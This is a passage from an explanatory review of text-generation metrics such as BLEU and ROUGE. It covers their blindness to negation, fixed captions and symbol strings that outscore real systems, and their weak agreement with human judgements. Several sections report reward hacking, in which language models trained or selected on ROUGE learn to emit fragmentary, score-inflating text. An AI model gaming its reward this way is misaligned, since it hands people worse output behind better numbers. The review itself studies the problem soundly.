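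Suppose people took 0.8 off the score for the negated forecast and, as they should, nothing for the synonym in the mango sentence. ROUGE-L falls by 0.077 for the negation and 0.2 for the synonym, so it would penalize the negation by about 0.72 too little and the synonym by 0.2 too much. BLEU would penalize the negation by 0.29 too little and the synonym by 1 too much. BLEU comes closer than ROUGE-L on the negation only because the sentence is so short, which is also why a harmless synonym reduces its score to zero.

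Across the six tasks, the study found large deviations on many templates. For example, reordering a summary's sentences or repeating a phrase hardly changed most metrics' scores. Negation was a problem even for metrics built on language models.

The weak point of this study is its edits. Karpinska and colleagues object that many of them change more than one aspect of a sentence, that nobody checked them by hand, and that the translation part covers only Chinese to English. As an example of the first problem, the template for dropping words turns "I was being followed" into "I followed", which also reverses who follows whom and is much worse than an ordinary omission.

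### What do people think a negation costs?

Rating the template instead of the sentence avoids a problem that Boag and colleagues found in SICK, where annotators had rated how related the two meanings in each pair were, from 1 to 5. For the 337 pairs with a negated subject, the ratings centred on 3.6 and ranged from 2.5 to 4.5, although the edit was always the same. Boag and colleagues concluded that human ratings can be too inconsistent to judge metrics by. As further evidence, they report that on these pairs the automatic metrics METEOR, BADGER and TERp correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.91, but with the human ratings at only 0.03 to 0.09.

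The metrics' agreement is poor evidence that they were right. All three respond to how much wording two sentences share, and the same edit changes a larger share of a short sentence than of a long one, so they would agree even if none of them measured meaning.

The ratings are less strange than they look because raters were asked whether the sentences express related meanings, and "a man is playing a harp" is clearly related to "there is no man playing a harp". Someone asked whether the second sentence is an acceptable translation of the first would give it the lowest mark. A high BLEU score for a negated sentence is defensible as a measure of shared topic, but most people use BLEU to measure quality.

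Kané and colleagues took 300 sentences from a corpus labelled for logical relations. For each, they checked whether a metric ranked a sentence that follows from it above an unrelated sentence, and the unrelated sentence above a contradiction. In another experiment, they introduced random insertions, deletions and grammatical errors into 3,479 pairs of similar sentences to see whether scores fell as the damage grew.

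The paper reports two sets of results for these experiments, but the running text and the captions disagree about which set belongs to which experiment:

| Agreement with the correct order | BLEU | ROUGE | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned as grammatical errors (Spearman) | 0.472 | 0.528 | 0.718 |
| Captioned as grammatical errors (Kendall) | 0.419 | 0.478 | 0.667 |
| Captioned as logical relations (Spearman) | 0.216 | 0.255 | 0.744 |
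| Captioned as logical relations (Kendall) | 0.186 | 0.215 | 0.69 |

The captions are the more plausible guide, because the other studies also find that overlap scores respond to broken text much better than to contradiction. The conclusion about contradiction holds either way. Spearman's rank correlation and Kendall's tau both run from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.186 means that BLEU orders about 59% of pairs correctly, and 0.419 means about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

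This is far below the 97.5% that BLEU reached on negation in MUTT, because the tasks differ. In MUTT, the contradicting sentence is a copy of the original with a word or two changed, so it overlaps slightly less with the references. In the logic corpus, people wrote the sentences freely, so a sentence that follows from the first may share fewer words with it than one that contradicts it.

In a third experiment, Kané and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of sentence similarity on a standard benchmark. ROUGE correlated with the ratings at 0.47 and BLEU at 0.31. Their own model reached 0.92, but they had trained it on the same benchmark, so the gap overstates its advantage on new material.

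### What planted errors leave out

None of these tests measures how often real systems make each mistake. DEMETR gives about as much weight to a missing full stop as to a reversed statement, and few translation systems output words in random order. BLEU's perfect result on shuffled words raises its average but doesn't help anyone choose between two fluent systems. If those systems' errors are mostly wrong word choices, the relevant success rates are those between 65% and 75%.

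The tests also cover a narrow range of text. MUTT uses captions, DEMETR uses single sentences translated into English, mostly from news and informational texts, and Koch and colleagues use English news. Karpinska and colleagues note that DEMETR's sentence-level data cannot contain errors that appear only across sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence.

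A more basic limit is that an ordering test compares two nearly identical texts, whereas developers compare systems that word the same content differently. With add-one smoothing, adding "not" lowers the bridge sentence's score from 1 to 0.872 and its faithful paraphrase's score from 0.108 to 0.103, so an ordering test would record two successes out of two. But the copy that calls the bridge unsafe still scores 0.872, far above the 0.108 for the paraphrase that calls it safe, and the test doesn't compare those two.

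## Can meaningless text outscore a good answer?

The controlled tests altered good texts. Some researchers have instead searched for any text that raises the score, whether or not it answers anything. They found that captions ignoring the picture and unreadable "summaries" scored close to the output of good systems, and sometimes above it.

### One caption for every video

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched the training sentences for the one with the highest BLEU when given as the answer to every item. For MSVD, a collection of short videos with up to 41 English captions each, that sentence was "A man is playing". Used as the caption for all 670 test videos, it scored a BLEU of 30.6 out of 100, against 47.9 for a strong captioning model. Its METEOR score of 23.4 nearly equalled the 24.3 of a captioning system from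 2015.

Suppose a test set has 100 videos. Every video has captions containing "a" and "is", 60 have a caption with "a man is", and 20 have one with "is playing". Ten of those 20 have a caption with "a man is playing".

| n | n-grams in 100 copies of the sentence | matches | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 + 60 + 100 + 20 = 280 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 300 | 60 + 60 + 20 = 140 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 200 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 0.350 |
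| 4 | 100 | 10 | 0.100 |

BLEU is 0.327 if there are enough short captions to avoid a brevity penalty, although the sentence fits only ten videos. Scoring each video separately without smoothing would give 1 for those ten and 0 for the others, an average of 0.10. BLEU pools the counts across videos, so matches on "a man is" in the 50 videos where a man is doing something else also raise the score.

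Common words also account for much of the score on real captions. Caglayan and colleagues took one human caption per picture from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, and scored it against the other four. BLEU was 19.95. Replacing every "people" with a meaningless token lowered it only to 19.53, but replacing every "a", which made up 16.7% of all tokens, lowered it to 9.20. Blanking out the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered it less, to 13.63.

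The fixed sentence did less well where there were fewer captions to match:

| Test set | Fixed sentence | References | BLEU | BLEU of the best system listed | CIDEr | CIDEr of that system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD videos | "A man is playing" | up to 41 | 30.6 | 47.9 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| VATEX videos, in Chinese | "In a room, a man in black is dancing" | 10 | 21.7 | 32.6 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Flickr30k photographs | "A man in a blue shirt standing in front of a building" | 5 | 12.2 | 27.1 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
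| COCO photographs | "A pizza is sitting on top of a table" | 5 | 9.1 | 34.4 | 0.07 | 1.06 |
| DailyDialog conversations | "Where do you want to go?" | 5 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

CIDEr resists the trick because it gives common phrases almost no weight, the same feature that made adding "not" nearly free.

In the Chinese set, the fixed sentence, which describes a man dancing, scored about as well as captions people wrote for the videos. On the development videos, it had a BLEU of 19.2 and a ROUGE-L of 45.8. The human captions, each scored against the other nine people's captions, averaged 17.3 and 45.8. The fixed sentence had ten references to match instead of nine, which probably accounts for most of its lead on BLEU, so the scores are best treated as tied.

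Caglayan and colleagues chose each sentence using the test references, which would be cheating in a normal evaluation, so their figures are an upper limit for this method. They are still useful as a baseline. For example, a new captioning model with a BLEU of 32 on MSVD has hardly improved on a system that doesn't use the video at all.

### Strings that are not summaries

In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) tried to outscore good summarisers with obviously bad text. For each of 11,490 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, their system produced an output in two parts, one aimed at ROUGE and METEOR and the other at BERTScore.

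The first part is made of fragments of the article, joined without regard to sentence boundaries. For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, it includes "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew." This text scored 56.84 on ROUGE-1 and 47.26 on METEOR, while a readable summary by a leading system scored 55.45 and 40.03. The second part is a long run of symbols with no letters, the same for every article. An automatic search had found that these symbols score well on BERTScore.

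| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Fragments and symbols | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| The same, with shorter fragments | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

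The broken text scores higher than SimCLS, the best real summariser here, on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. It scores lower on ROUGE-2 because every join between fragments breaks a bigram. Allowing shorter fragments, as in the last row, raises ROUGE-1 because the text includes more of the right words, but lowers ROUGE-2 because there are more joins.

The two parts raise the scores in different ways. About three quarters of the words in a reference summary also occur in the article, and Mu and Lim trained a program to predict which ones. Their fragments therefore contain many of the right names and numbers, so the high ROUGE-1 partly reflects a real match in topic, though a reader still can't tell what happened. The symbols contain no information about the article. A single full stop, used as the summary of every article, averages about 0.89 on BERTScore, higher than any summariser in the table, but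 scores 0 on ROUGE and METEOR.

Mu and Lim admit that their strings are easy to spot, and suggest checking grammar before computing a score. They tried two such checks on 100 articles. A grammar-correction tool found more wrong with the broken text (2.64) than with the output of any of six real summarisers (1.59 to 2.17). The other check measured how many grammatical relations a summary shares with its reference, much like the relation scores for swapped roles. The broken text scored 0.168, below the summariser SimCLS (0.202) but above the pointer-generator (0.131), an older system that writes readable summaries. So a relation score wouldn't necessarily keep such text out.

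### Training a summariser on ROUGE

Mu and Lim built their bad system on purpose, but a training method can produce one by accident. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes a summariser trained to raise its ROUGE-L score through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a reward instead of from examples to copy. At each training step, the model wrote two summaries of an article, one by always choosing the most likely next word and one by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Training then made the random summary more likely in future if it had the higher ROUGE-L score, and less likely if it had the lower.

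They compared this model with one trained in the usual way, to predict the next word of human summaries, and with one trained on a mixture of both goals. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Trained to | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predict human summaries | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| raise ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
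| do both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE wrote the worst summaries by a wide margin. Its typical fault was ending a summary with sentence fragments. One summary of a motor-racing report reads "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and then continues in single words. That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the ordinary model's summary of the same report scored 41.58.

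The formula explains why scraps pay. Let M be the number of matches, c the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference, so that F1 = 2M ÷ (c + r). Now add one word that has a probability q of matching. The expected score is 2(M + q) ÷ (c + r + 1), which is higher than before whenever

q > M ÷ (c + r) = F1 ÷ 2

A summary with an F1 of 0.40 therefore gains, on average, from any extra word with more than a 20% chance of matching. Common words such as "in" and "the" often exceed that chance when the reference has fifty words. For example, all seven tokens of the candidate "the bridge is safe for trucks ." match the original bridge sentence, giving a ROUGE-1 score of 14/27 = 0.519. Adding the words "and on in will of at", which someone could guess without seeing the reference, produces four more matches and raises the score to 22/33 = 0.667.

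The threshold is lower when scores are usually low. ROUGE-2 was about 15 out of 100 for these models, so adding any bigram with more than an 8% chance of matching would tend to raise the score. Consistent with this, when Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed goal solved the problem in their experiment, because the part that predicts human summaries penalises text that nobody would write. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) also mixed ordinary training into all its reinforcement experiments, including the one that used ROUGE-L as the reward, to keep summaries readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the pure ROUGE model of Paulus and colleagues out of its comparison because that model's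 summaries were hard to read.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Selecting outputs by score has a similar effect without any training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had a language model write up to 2,048 summaries of the same Reddit post and kept the one with the best score. Choosing from more drafts optimizes the score more strongly. They tried both ROUGE and reward models, which are language models trained on human choices between two summaries, as the score. People then compared the selected summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

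With ROUGE, quality peaked after less selection and at a much lower level than with the reward models, then declined faster. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that optimising ROUGE doesn't consistently improve quality. ROUGE performed worse even though it compares each draft with a human summary of the same post, so a good answer guided the selection.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. For two summaries by a model trained only on examples, it gave the higher score to the one people preferred about 57% of the time. For two summaries by a model trained on human preferences, the figure was 49.9%, no better than chance. The second comparison was also harder for people, and agreement between human judges dropped from about 70% to 60%. But the larger reward model still agreed with the judges in 62% of cases.

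Reward models have the same weakness in a milder form. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser hard against an early reward model, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

### Overlap scores as rewards since 2025

Developers can still choose these scores as a training signal. OpenAI's guide to graders, the programs that score a model's answers during evaluation or training, and Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* guide both list BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE as options. Three recent experiments tested the effect of training a current type of language model on such a score. In each, the model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and training made those that scored above average more likely.

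Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained models to write long answers to questions and instructions, using ROUGE-L as the reward. After training, the average grade from GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 3.21 to 2.62 for one half that size. The larger model's share of repeated bigrams rose from 4.69% to 8.59%. Four of the researchers graded answers to a smaller sample of 150 prompts and saw no harm, giving the larger model 3.21 before training and 3.31 after. ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 during training, so the model had not changed much, which may be why the damage was slight.

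The results for translation are mixed. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on BLEU, on the learned metric COMETKiwi, or on the sum of the two. COMETKiwi rates a translation against its source text without a reference. Another learned metric, XCOMET, served as a check because none of the models were trained on it.

| Reward | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
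|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on BLEU alone raised BLEU for translation into both English and Chinese. Both learned metrics fell by about three points for English but rose slightly for Chinese. Feng and colleagues describe the resulting translations as literal and sometimes short on nuance, which is very different from the fragments of 2017. Combining the rewards gave the highest BLEU, higher than training on BLEU alone. There were no human ratings, so the evidence on quality depends on how reliable the learned metrics are.

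In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) rewarded a model with SARI, which scores simplified sentences by counting the n-grams a system correctly adds, deletes or keeps. They chose it "out of necessity rather than preference", because Catalan has no simplification metric that works without references. Before training, the model often failed to stop and kept writing until it reached the length limit. These outputs often had a higher SARI than the same outputs cut off at the right point, because more text can match more n-grams.

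Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever an output was more than five words longer than its reference:

penalty = e^(−4 × excess words ÷ words in the reference)

For a 20-word reference and a 30-word output, the length penalty leaves e^(−2), or 14%, of the reward. Nearly half of the outputs incurred the penalty early in training, and at most 5% did later. The penalty worked, but the researchers added it only after noticing the fault. It would not catch a fluent sentence of the right length that contains "not" where the reference doesn't.

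### Why a usable ranking can be a bad target

Suppose that one in every 100 drafts a system writes is wrong or garbled but gets a higher BLEU score than all the good ones, and that BLEU ranks the other 99 sensibly. Someone who takes a single draft gets a bad one 1% of the time, and a researcher studying the score on such drafts would hardly notice the problem. Someone who writes N drafts and keeps the best-scoring one gets a bad one with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10% for ten drafts, 63% for a hundred and practically 100% for a thousand. Training on the score favors bad drafts even more strongly, because it also makes the system write them more often.

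In the bridge example, the version with "is not safe" has a higher BLEU score than either the version with "is sound" or the one without "heavy". A system choosing among these three by BLEU would therefore report that the bridge is unsafe.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a formal definition of reward hacking from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. A score can be hacked on a given set of systems if switching from one system to another can raise the average score while lowering the average true quality. The same score can therefore be safe on one set and unsafe on a larger one. For example, BERTScore might rank six real summarisers correctly but put a seventh system that only prints full stops first.

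This partly supports the reply that ordinary systems don't produce such strings. Mu and Lim also note that most summarisers learn by predicting human-written text, so their attack doesn't affect how well those systems work. When a model is trained that way and only its first answer is scored, high-scoring garbled text is rare, and overlap scores fail mainly on negation and paraphrase.

The reply weakens as the score gains influence over the output. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's choices have moved from those of the model it started as, can limit that influence. Keeping the best of N drafts gives a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.19 for two drafts and 6.6 for 2,048. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking but that some recent work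 omits it. Feng and colleagues omitted it because it seemed to keep their model from trying answers of different lengths. Their translations stayed readable over one pass through 13,130 training examples, but might not in a longer run.

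## How far do these failures distort comparisons between real systems?

Most researchers run two systems on the same test set and call the one with the higher BLEU or ROUGE score better. The IBM group defended this practice by arguing that unfair mismatches affect all systems alike and cancel out over many sentences. That is true of some mismatches but not others, and we can tell which with simple arithmetic.

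### A thousand sentences

Suppose a system translates 1,000 sentences, each with a 20-token reference, and reproduces every reference exactly, except that 20 of its outputs gain a "not" like the one in the bridge sentence. The pooled counts give these precisions:

| n | n-grams in all outputs | unmatched | pₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,020 | 20 | 0.9990 |
| 2 | 19,020 | 40 | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 18,020 | 60 | 0.9967 |
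| 4 | 17,020 | 80 | 0.9953 |

The outputs are slightly longer than the references, so there is no brevity penalty. One output in fifty now contradicts its source, and BLEU has dropped from 100 to 99.72.

Real systems lose even less. If a system's matches are spread evenly through its outputs, 20 extra words lower each precision by the same proportion as before, so BLEU loses 0.28% of its value. A score of 30 drops to 29.92, which most papers would round to 29.9.

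A second system makes no mistakes but uses a synonym for one word in each of 100 of the 1,000 sentences. Its BLEU is 98.60, so BLEU scores the system with 20 false statements 1.1 points higher. With 100,000 sentences and the same rates of errors and synonyms, the gap would still be 1.1 points. A larger test set averages out chance effects, such as a reference that happens to match one system's word choice, but the second system's synonyms lower its score in every batch of sentences.

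Pooling the counts also gives long sentences more weight. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2025) shows this with a simplified BLEU that has only one precision. The pooled score is then an average of the sentences' precisions, weighted by sentence length. A 40-word sentence about parking counts eight times as much as "do not cross the bridge". On data from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual translation conference and competition, averages of sentence scores agreed with human judgements much better than pooled scores did. But averaging doesn't help with lost negations. In the example above, the average of the sentence scores falls by 0.27 points, compared with 0.28 for the pooled score.

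### Two systems that BLEU underrated

The best-known failure in a real comparison comes from NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. Human judges rated one entry the best, but BLEU ranked it sixth. That entry wrote "will not attend" where the reference had "boycott".

Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted the seven entries' human ratings against their BLEU scores and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line fit to the BLEU scores explains. When they excluded the misplaced entry, R² rose from 0.14 to 0.87 for adequacy (how much of the content came through) and from 0.002 to 0.742 for fluency.

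The other six entries were all phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same parallel texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. People had helped to write the seventh. BLEU ranked the similar systems fairly well but misplaced the one that worked differently, which was also the best. With only seven data points, the fit can look good or useless depending on whether that one entry is included.

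An entry with human editors is unusual, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also tested Systran, a commercial program that translated by hand-written rules. They compared it with two statistical systems on French-to-English text from the European Parliament. One statistical system had learned from 14 to 15 million words per language. They chose the other, which had learned from a sixty-fourth of that, because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far better than expected from its BLEU score.

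BLEU may have favored the statistical systems partly because of the test text. Those systems had trained on the same kind of parliamentary speech and learned its stock phrases, while Systran's developers had written their rules for general use. This advantage doesn't cancel out when the systems are compared, because the judges could accept either of two correct wordings, but BLEU counted only the one the parliament's translators preferred.

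### How well does BLEU agree with people overall?

Two cases can't show how common such failures are. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter treated BLEU as medical researchers treat a surrogate endpoint, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which they measure instead of how long the patient lives. A surrogate is useful only if studies show that it predicts the real outcome. Following a German standard for medical evidence, Reiter called a correlation of 0.85 or more high, 0.70 to 0.85 medium, and below 0.70 low.

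Only one kind of correlation was mostly medium or high: that between whole translation systems' BLEU scores and their human ratings. Correlations for single translated texts were poor, and so were those for other kinds of text generation, whether for single texts or whole systems. Even the best kind varied widely from year to year in the same competition, on news text and with the same two languages:

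| WMT round | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The organisers used a rank correlation up to 2013 and Pearson's correlation from 2014, so the early and late figures aren't strictly comparable. BLEU hardly changed in those years, but the systems did. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that the low correlations up to 2012 reflect strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores, as Systran did. By 2016 few teams entered such systems, and people mostly preferred the statistical ones. A score that works while everyone builds the same kind of system can fail when somebody builds a new kind, and nobody knows in advance whether it will.

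Almost all of these studies compared BLEU with human ratings given in an artificial setting. Only one of the 34 papers compared whole systems' BLEU scores with how well people did a task using the output, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

### One bad system makes a good correlation

A high correlation between BLEU and human ratings can also mislead. Suppose four systems have human ratings of 70, 71, 72 and 73 and BLEU scores of 31, 29, 32 and 30. The correlation is exactly 0. Adding a fifth, plainly broken system with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 15 raises it to 0.98, but BLEU still can't rank the four systems that a developer would actually choose from.

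Mathur and colleagues found this pattern in the 2019 WMT data. They defined an outlier as a system whose human rating was far from the median, and recalculated the correlations without the outliers.

| Translation direction | Systems | Outliers | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Kazakh | 11 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to German | 22 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
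| Chinese to English | 15 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Lithuanian to English | 11 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The last row shows the reverse, a case where BLEU overrated a poor system. Leaving that system out improved the correlation but hid BLEU's mistake. The IBM group's original evidence for BLEU, which mixed human translators with programs, resembles the invented example.

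Correlations also don't show a developer whether a given gain in BLEU means a better system. Mathur and colleagues therefore looked at all 1,362 pairs of systems that had competed in the same translation direction in 2019, and checked whether people had also found a significant difference when the BLEU scores differed significantly.

When the BLEU difference between two systems was not significant, people still judged one better in about half of the pairs. When the difference was significant but less than 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half. Even with a gap of 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Reiter titled a July 2020 blog post "Small differences in BLEU are meaningless". Most published improvements are 1 to 2 points, and at that size a BLEU gain matched a real improvement about half the time.

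The largest test of this kind, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), came a year later. It used 2.3 million human judgements of sentences, which Microsoft had collected from 2018 to early 2021 while developing its own translation systems. Paid bilingual speakers rated each translation against the source text without seeing a reference, so translations gained no advantage from wording close to the reference.

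Across 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEU gave the higher score to the system that people rated higher in 74.6% of cases, against 50% by chance. Many of those pairs were practically tied. In the 1,717 pairs where people saw a significant difference, BLEU agreed with them in 88.2%, compared with 96.5% for the learned metric COMET. BLEU favored the wrong system in 203 of these pairs, and in half of those its scores differed by more than 1.3 points. Researchers have commonly treated gaps of one or two points as reliable.

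Significance tests on the scores help. BLEU's accuracy rises from 74.6% over all pairs of systems to 83.4% when one ignores every pair for which a resampling test finds the difference in BLEU too small to trust. But people had seen a clear difference in 27.4% of the ignored pairs.

BLEU's reliability also depends on the kind of text. On transcribed parliamentary discussions, BLEU identified the better system in only 61.5% of 78 clearly different pairs, compared with 93.6% for COMET. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that string matching works poorly when the source is hesitant, broken speech and the expected translation is fluent. The sample is small, but the result fits the other evidence that a match with one reference means less when translators have more legitimate freedom.

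### When language models write the text

All these comparisons involved older translation systems. Mathur and colleagues found no consistent trend in BLEU's reliability as systems improve. The 2019 WMT report had seemed to show a decline, because BLEU's correlation with human judgements shrank or turned negative among the four best systems. But when Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlation for every group of four neighbouring systems, from worst to best, it varied from perfect agreement to perfect disagreement. With so few systems of nearly equal quality, chance can produce almost any correlation.

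A language model that answers well in its own words shares few long n-grams with any reference, so score differences between two such models partly reflect which model's style is closer to the reference writer's. This fits ROUGE's failure to rank the better summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

Results are more mixed in a benchmark of six Indian languages. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, native speakers rated about 2,600 summaries and 2,600 translations by two general language models, GPT-4o mini and Command R+, and by systems built for Indian languages. The table shows how closely several scores correlate with those ratings across individual texts.

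| Score | Summaries: faithful to the article | Summaries: cover the main points | Summaries: coherent | Translations: meaning kept | Translations: fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (up to trigrams) | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.087 | 0.210 | 0.276 |
| ROUGE-2 (recall) | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.141 | 0.189 | 0.246 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.251 | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.311 | 0.379 |

ROUGE-2 measured summaries' faithfulness and coverage of the main points as well as a large language model prompted to grade them. The comparison somewhat favors ROUGE, because the table uses the best of 48 ROUGE versions, chosen on the same data. None of these correlations is high, so choosing between two summaries by any of the three metrics would often give the wrong answer.

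### ROUGE as the judge of correct answers

In the most damaging recent cases, ROUGE supplies the labels that another experiment depends on, rather than ranking systems directly. One example is hallucination detection, which tries to tell when a language model's answer is false. Researchers test detectors on questions with known answers, so they must first label each of the model's answers as right or wrong. Many papers call an answer right if its ROUGE-L score against the known answer is at least 0.3.

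This rule can reject correct answers and accept false ones. If the known answer is "1932" and the model writes "the bridge opened to traffic in 1932 .", only one token matches and ROUGE-L is 2/9 = 0.22, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the known answer is "the bridge opened in 1932" and the model writes "the bridge opened in 1923", ROUGE-L is 0.8 and the false answer counts as correct.

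The first error is the more common one with models that give long answers. If an answer of c tokens contains all r tokens of the reference answer in order, its ROUGE-L is 2r ÷ (c + r), which reaches the 0.3 threshold only if c is at most 5.67 times r. A 100-token answer to a question with a five-token reference can't pass, however accurate it is.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with the judgments of three people who checked 200 answers a Mistral model had given to questions from Google searches. ROUGE flagged 96% of the answers they considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. ROUGE scored 0.142 on a measure of agreement with the annotators, while a GPT-4o mini judge scored 0.723. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on answers drawn at random.

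The study then retested several published detectors using labels from the GPT-4o mini judge. Each figure below is the probability that a detector gives a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector (same Mistral model and questions) | Labels from ROUGE | Labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank, from the model's internal activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
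| Eigenscore, also from internal activations | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity, how improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy, how much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last of the four to first. Perplexity, which looked strong, turns out to be little better than guessing. (The paper describes its fall as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original 0.852, it is 31%.)

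Length explains much of this. ROUGE marks long answers as wrong, so its labels mostly measure length, and a detector that does the same will agree with them. For this model, eRank and Eigenscore correlate with answer length at 0.80 and 0.89. Repeating sentences in the model's answers, without adding any information, raised measured detection performance from 0.852 to 0.964. Wrong answers do tend to be longer, so length is a real clue, but a weaker one than the ROUGE labels suggested.

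The distortion was smaller in other cases. For a Llama model, the average results for perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed when the labels changed. Putting five examples of short answers in the prompt also narrowed the gap for most detectors, because the model then answered in the same format as the references. ROUGE labels are thus most misleading when the reference is a word or a name and the model answers in full sentences, as it does in normal use.

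### Testing whether a model has forgotten

A related problem affects research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge, such as private details or copyrighted text, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Several standard benchmarks ask the model about the removed material, compare its replies with the original answers by ROUGE, and count a low score as forgetting. They also ask about material the model should keep, where a high score counts as success.

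The failures of overlap affect both readings. Suppose the original answer is "fans can write to her at" followed by an email address, seven tokens long. The unlearned model replies with a 30-token paragraph that shares only the address with the original. ROUGE-L is 2/37 = 0.05, which looks like excellent forgetting even though the reply discloses the one detail that mattered. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a report by competitors in a contest on unlearning, warns of this kind of leak. *ReLearn* (2025) attributes the weakness to ROUGE-L giving every token equal weight.

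The opposite error makes a successful unlearning method look bad. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples in which a model has lost a fact and invents another, but follows the sentence pattern of the original answer. The resulting high ROUGE-L score wrongly suggests that the model still has the fact. On material the model is meant to keep, accurate answers in new words get low scores, as if unlearning had made them worse.

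Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of 360 answers and found poor agreement. A Gemini model asked whether each answer was correct matched the human judgements almost perfectly. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, replacing ROUGE with the Gemini judge changed both the ranking of unlearning methods and the gaps between them. The researchers had an interest in this change, because they also propose a method that does well under the new evaluation, but their finding about ROUGE rests on the human judgements.

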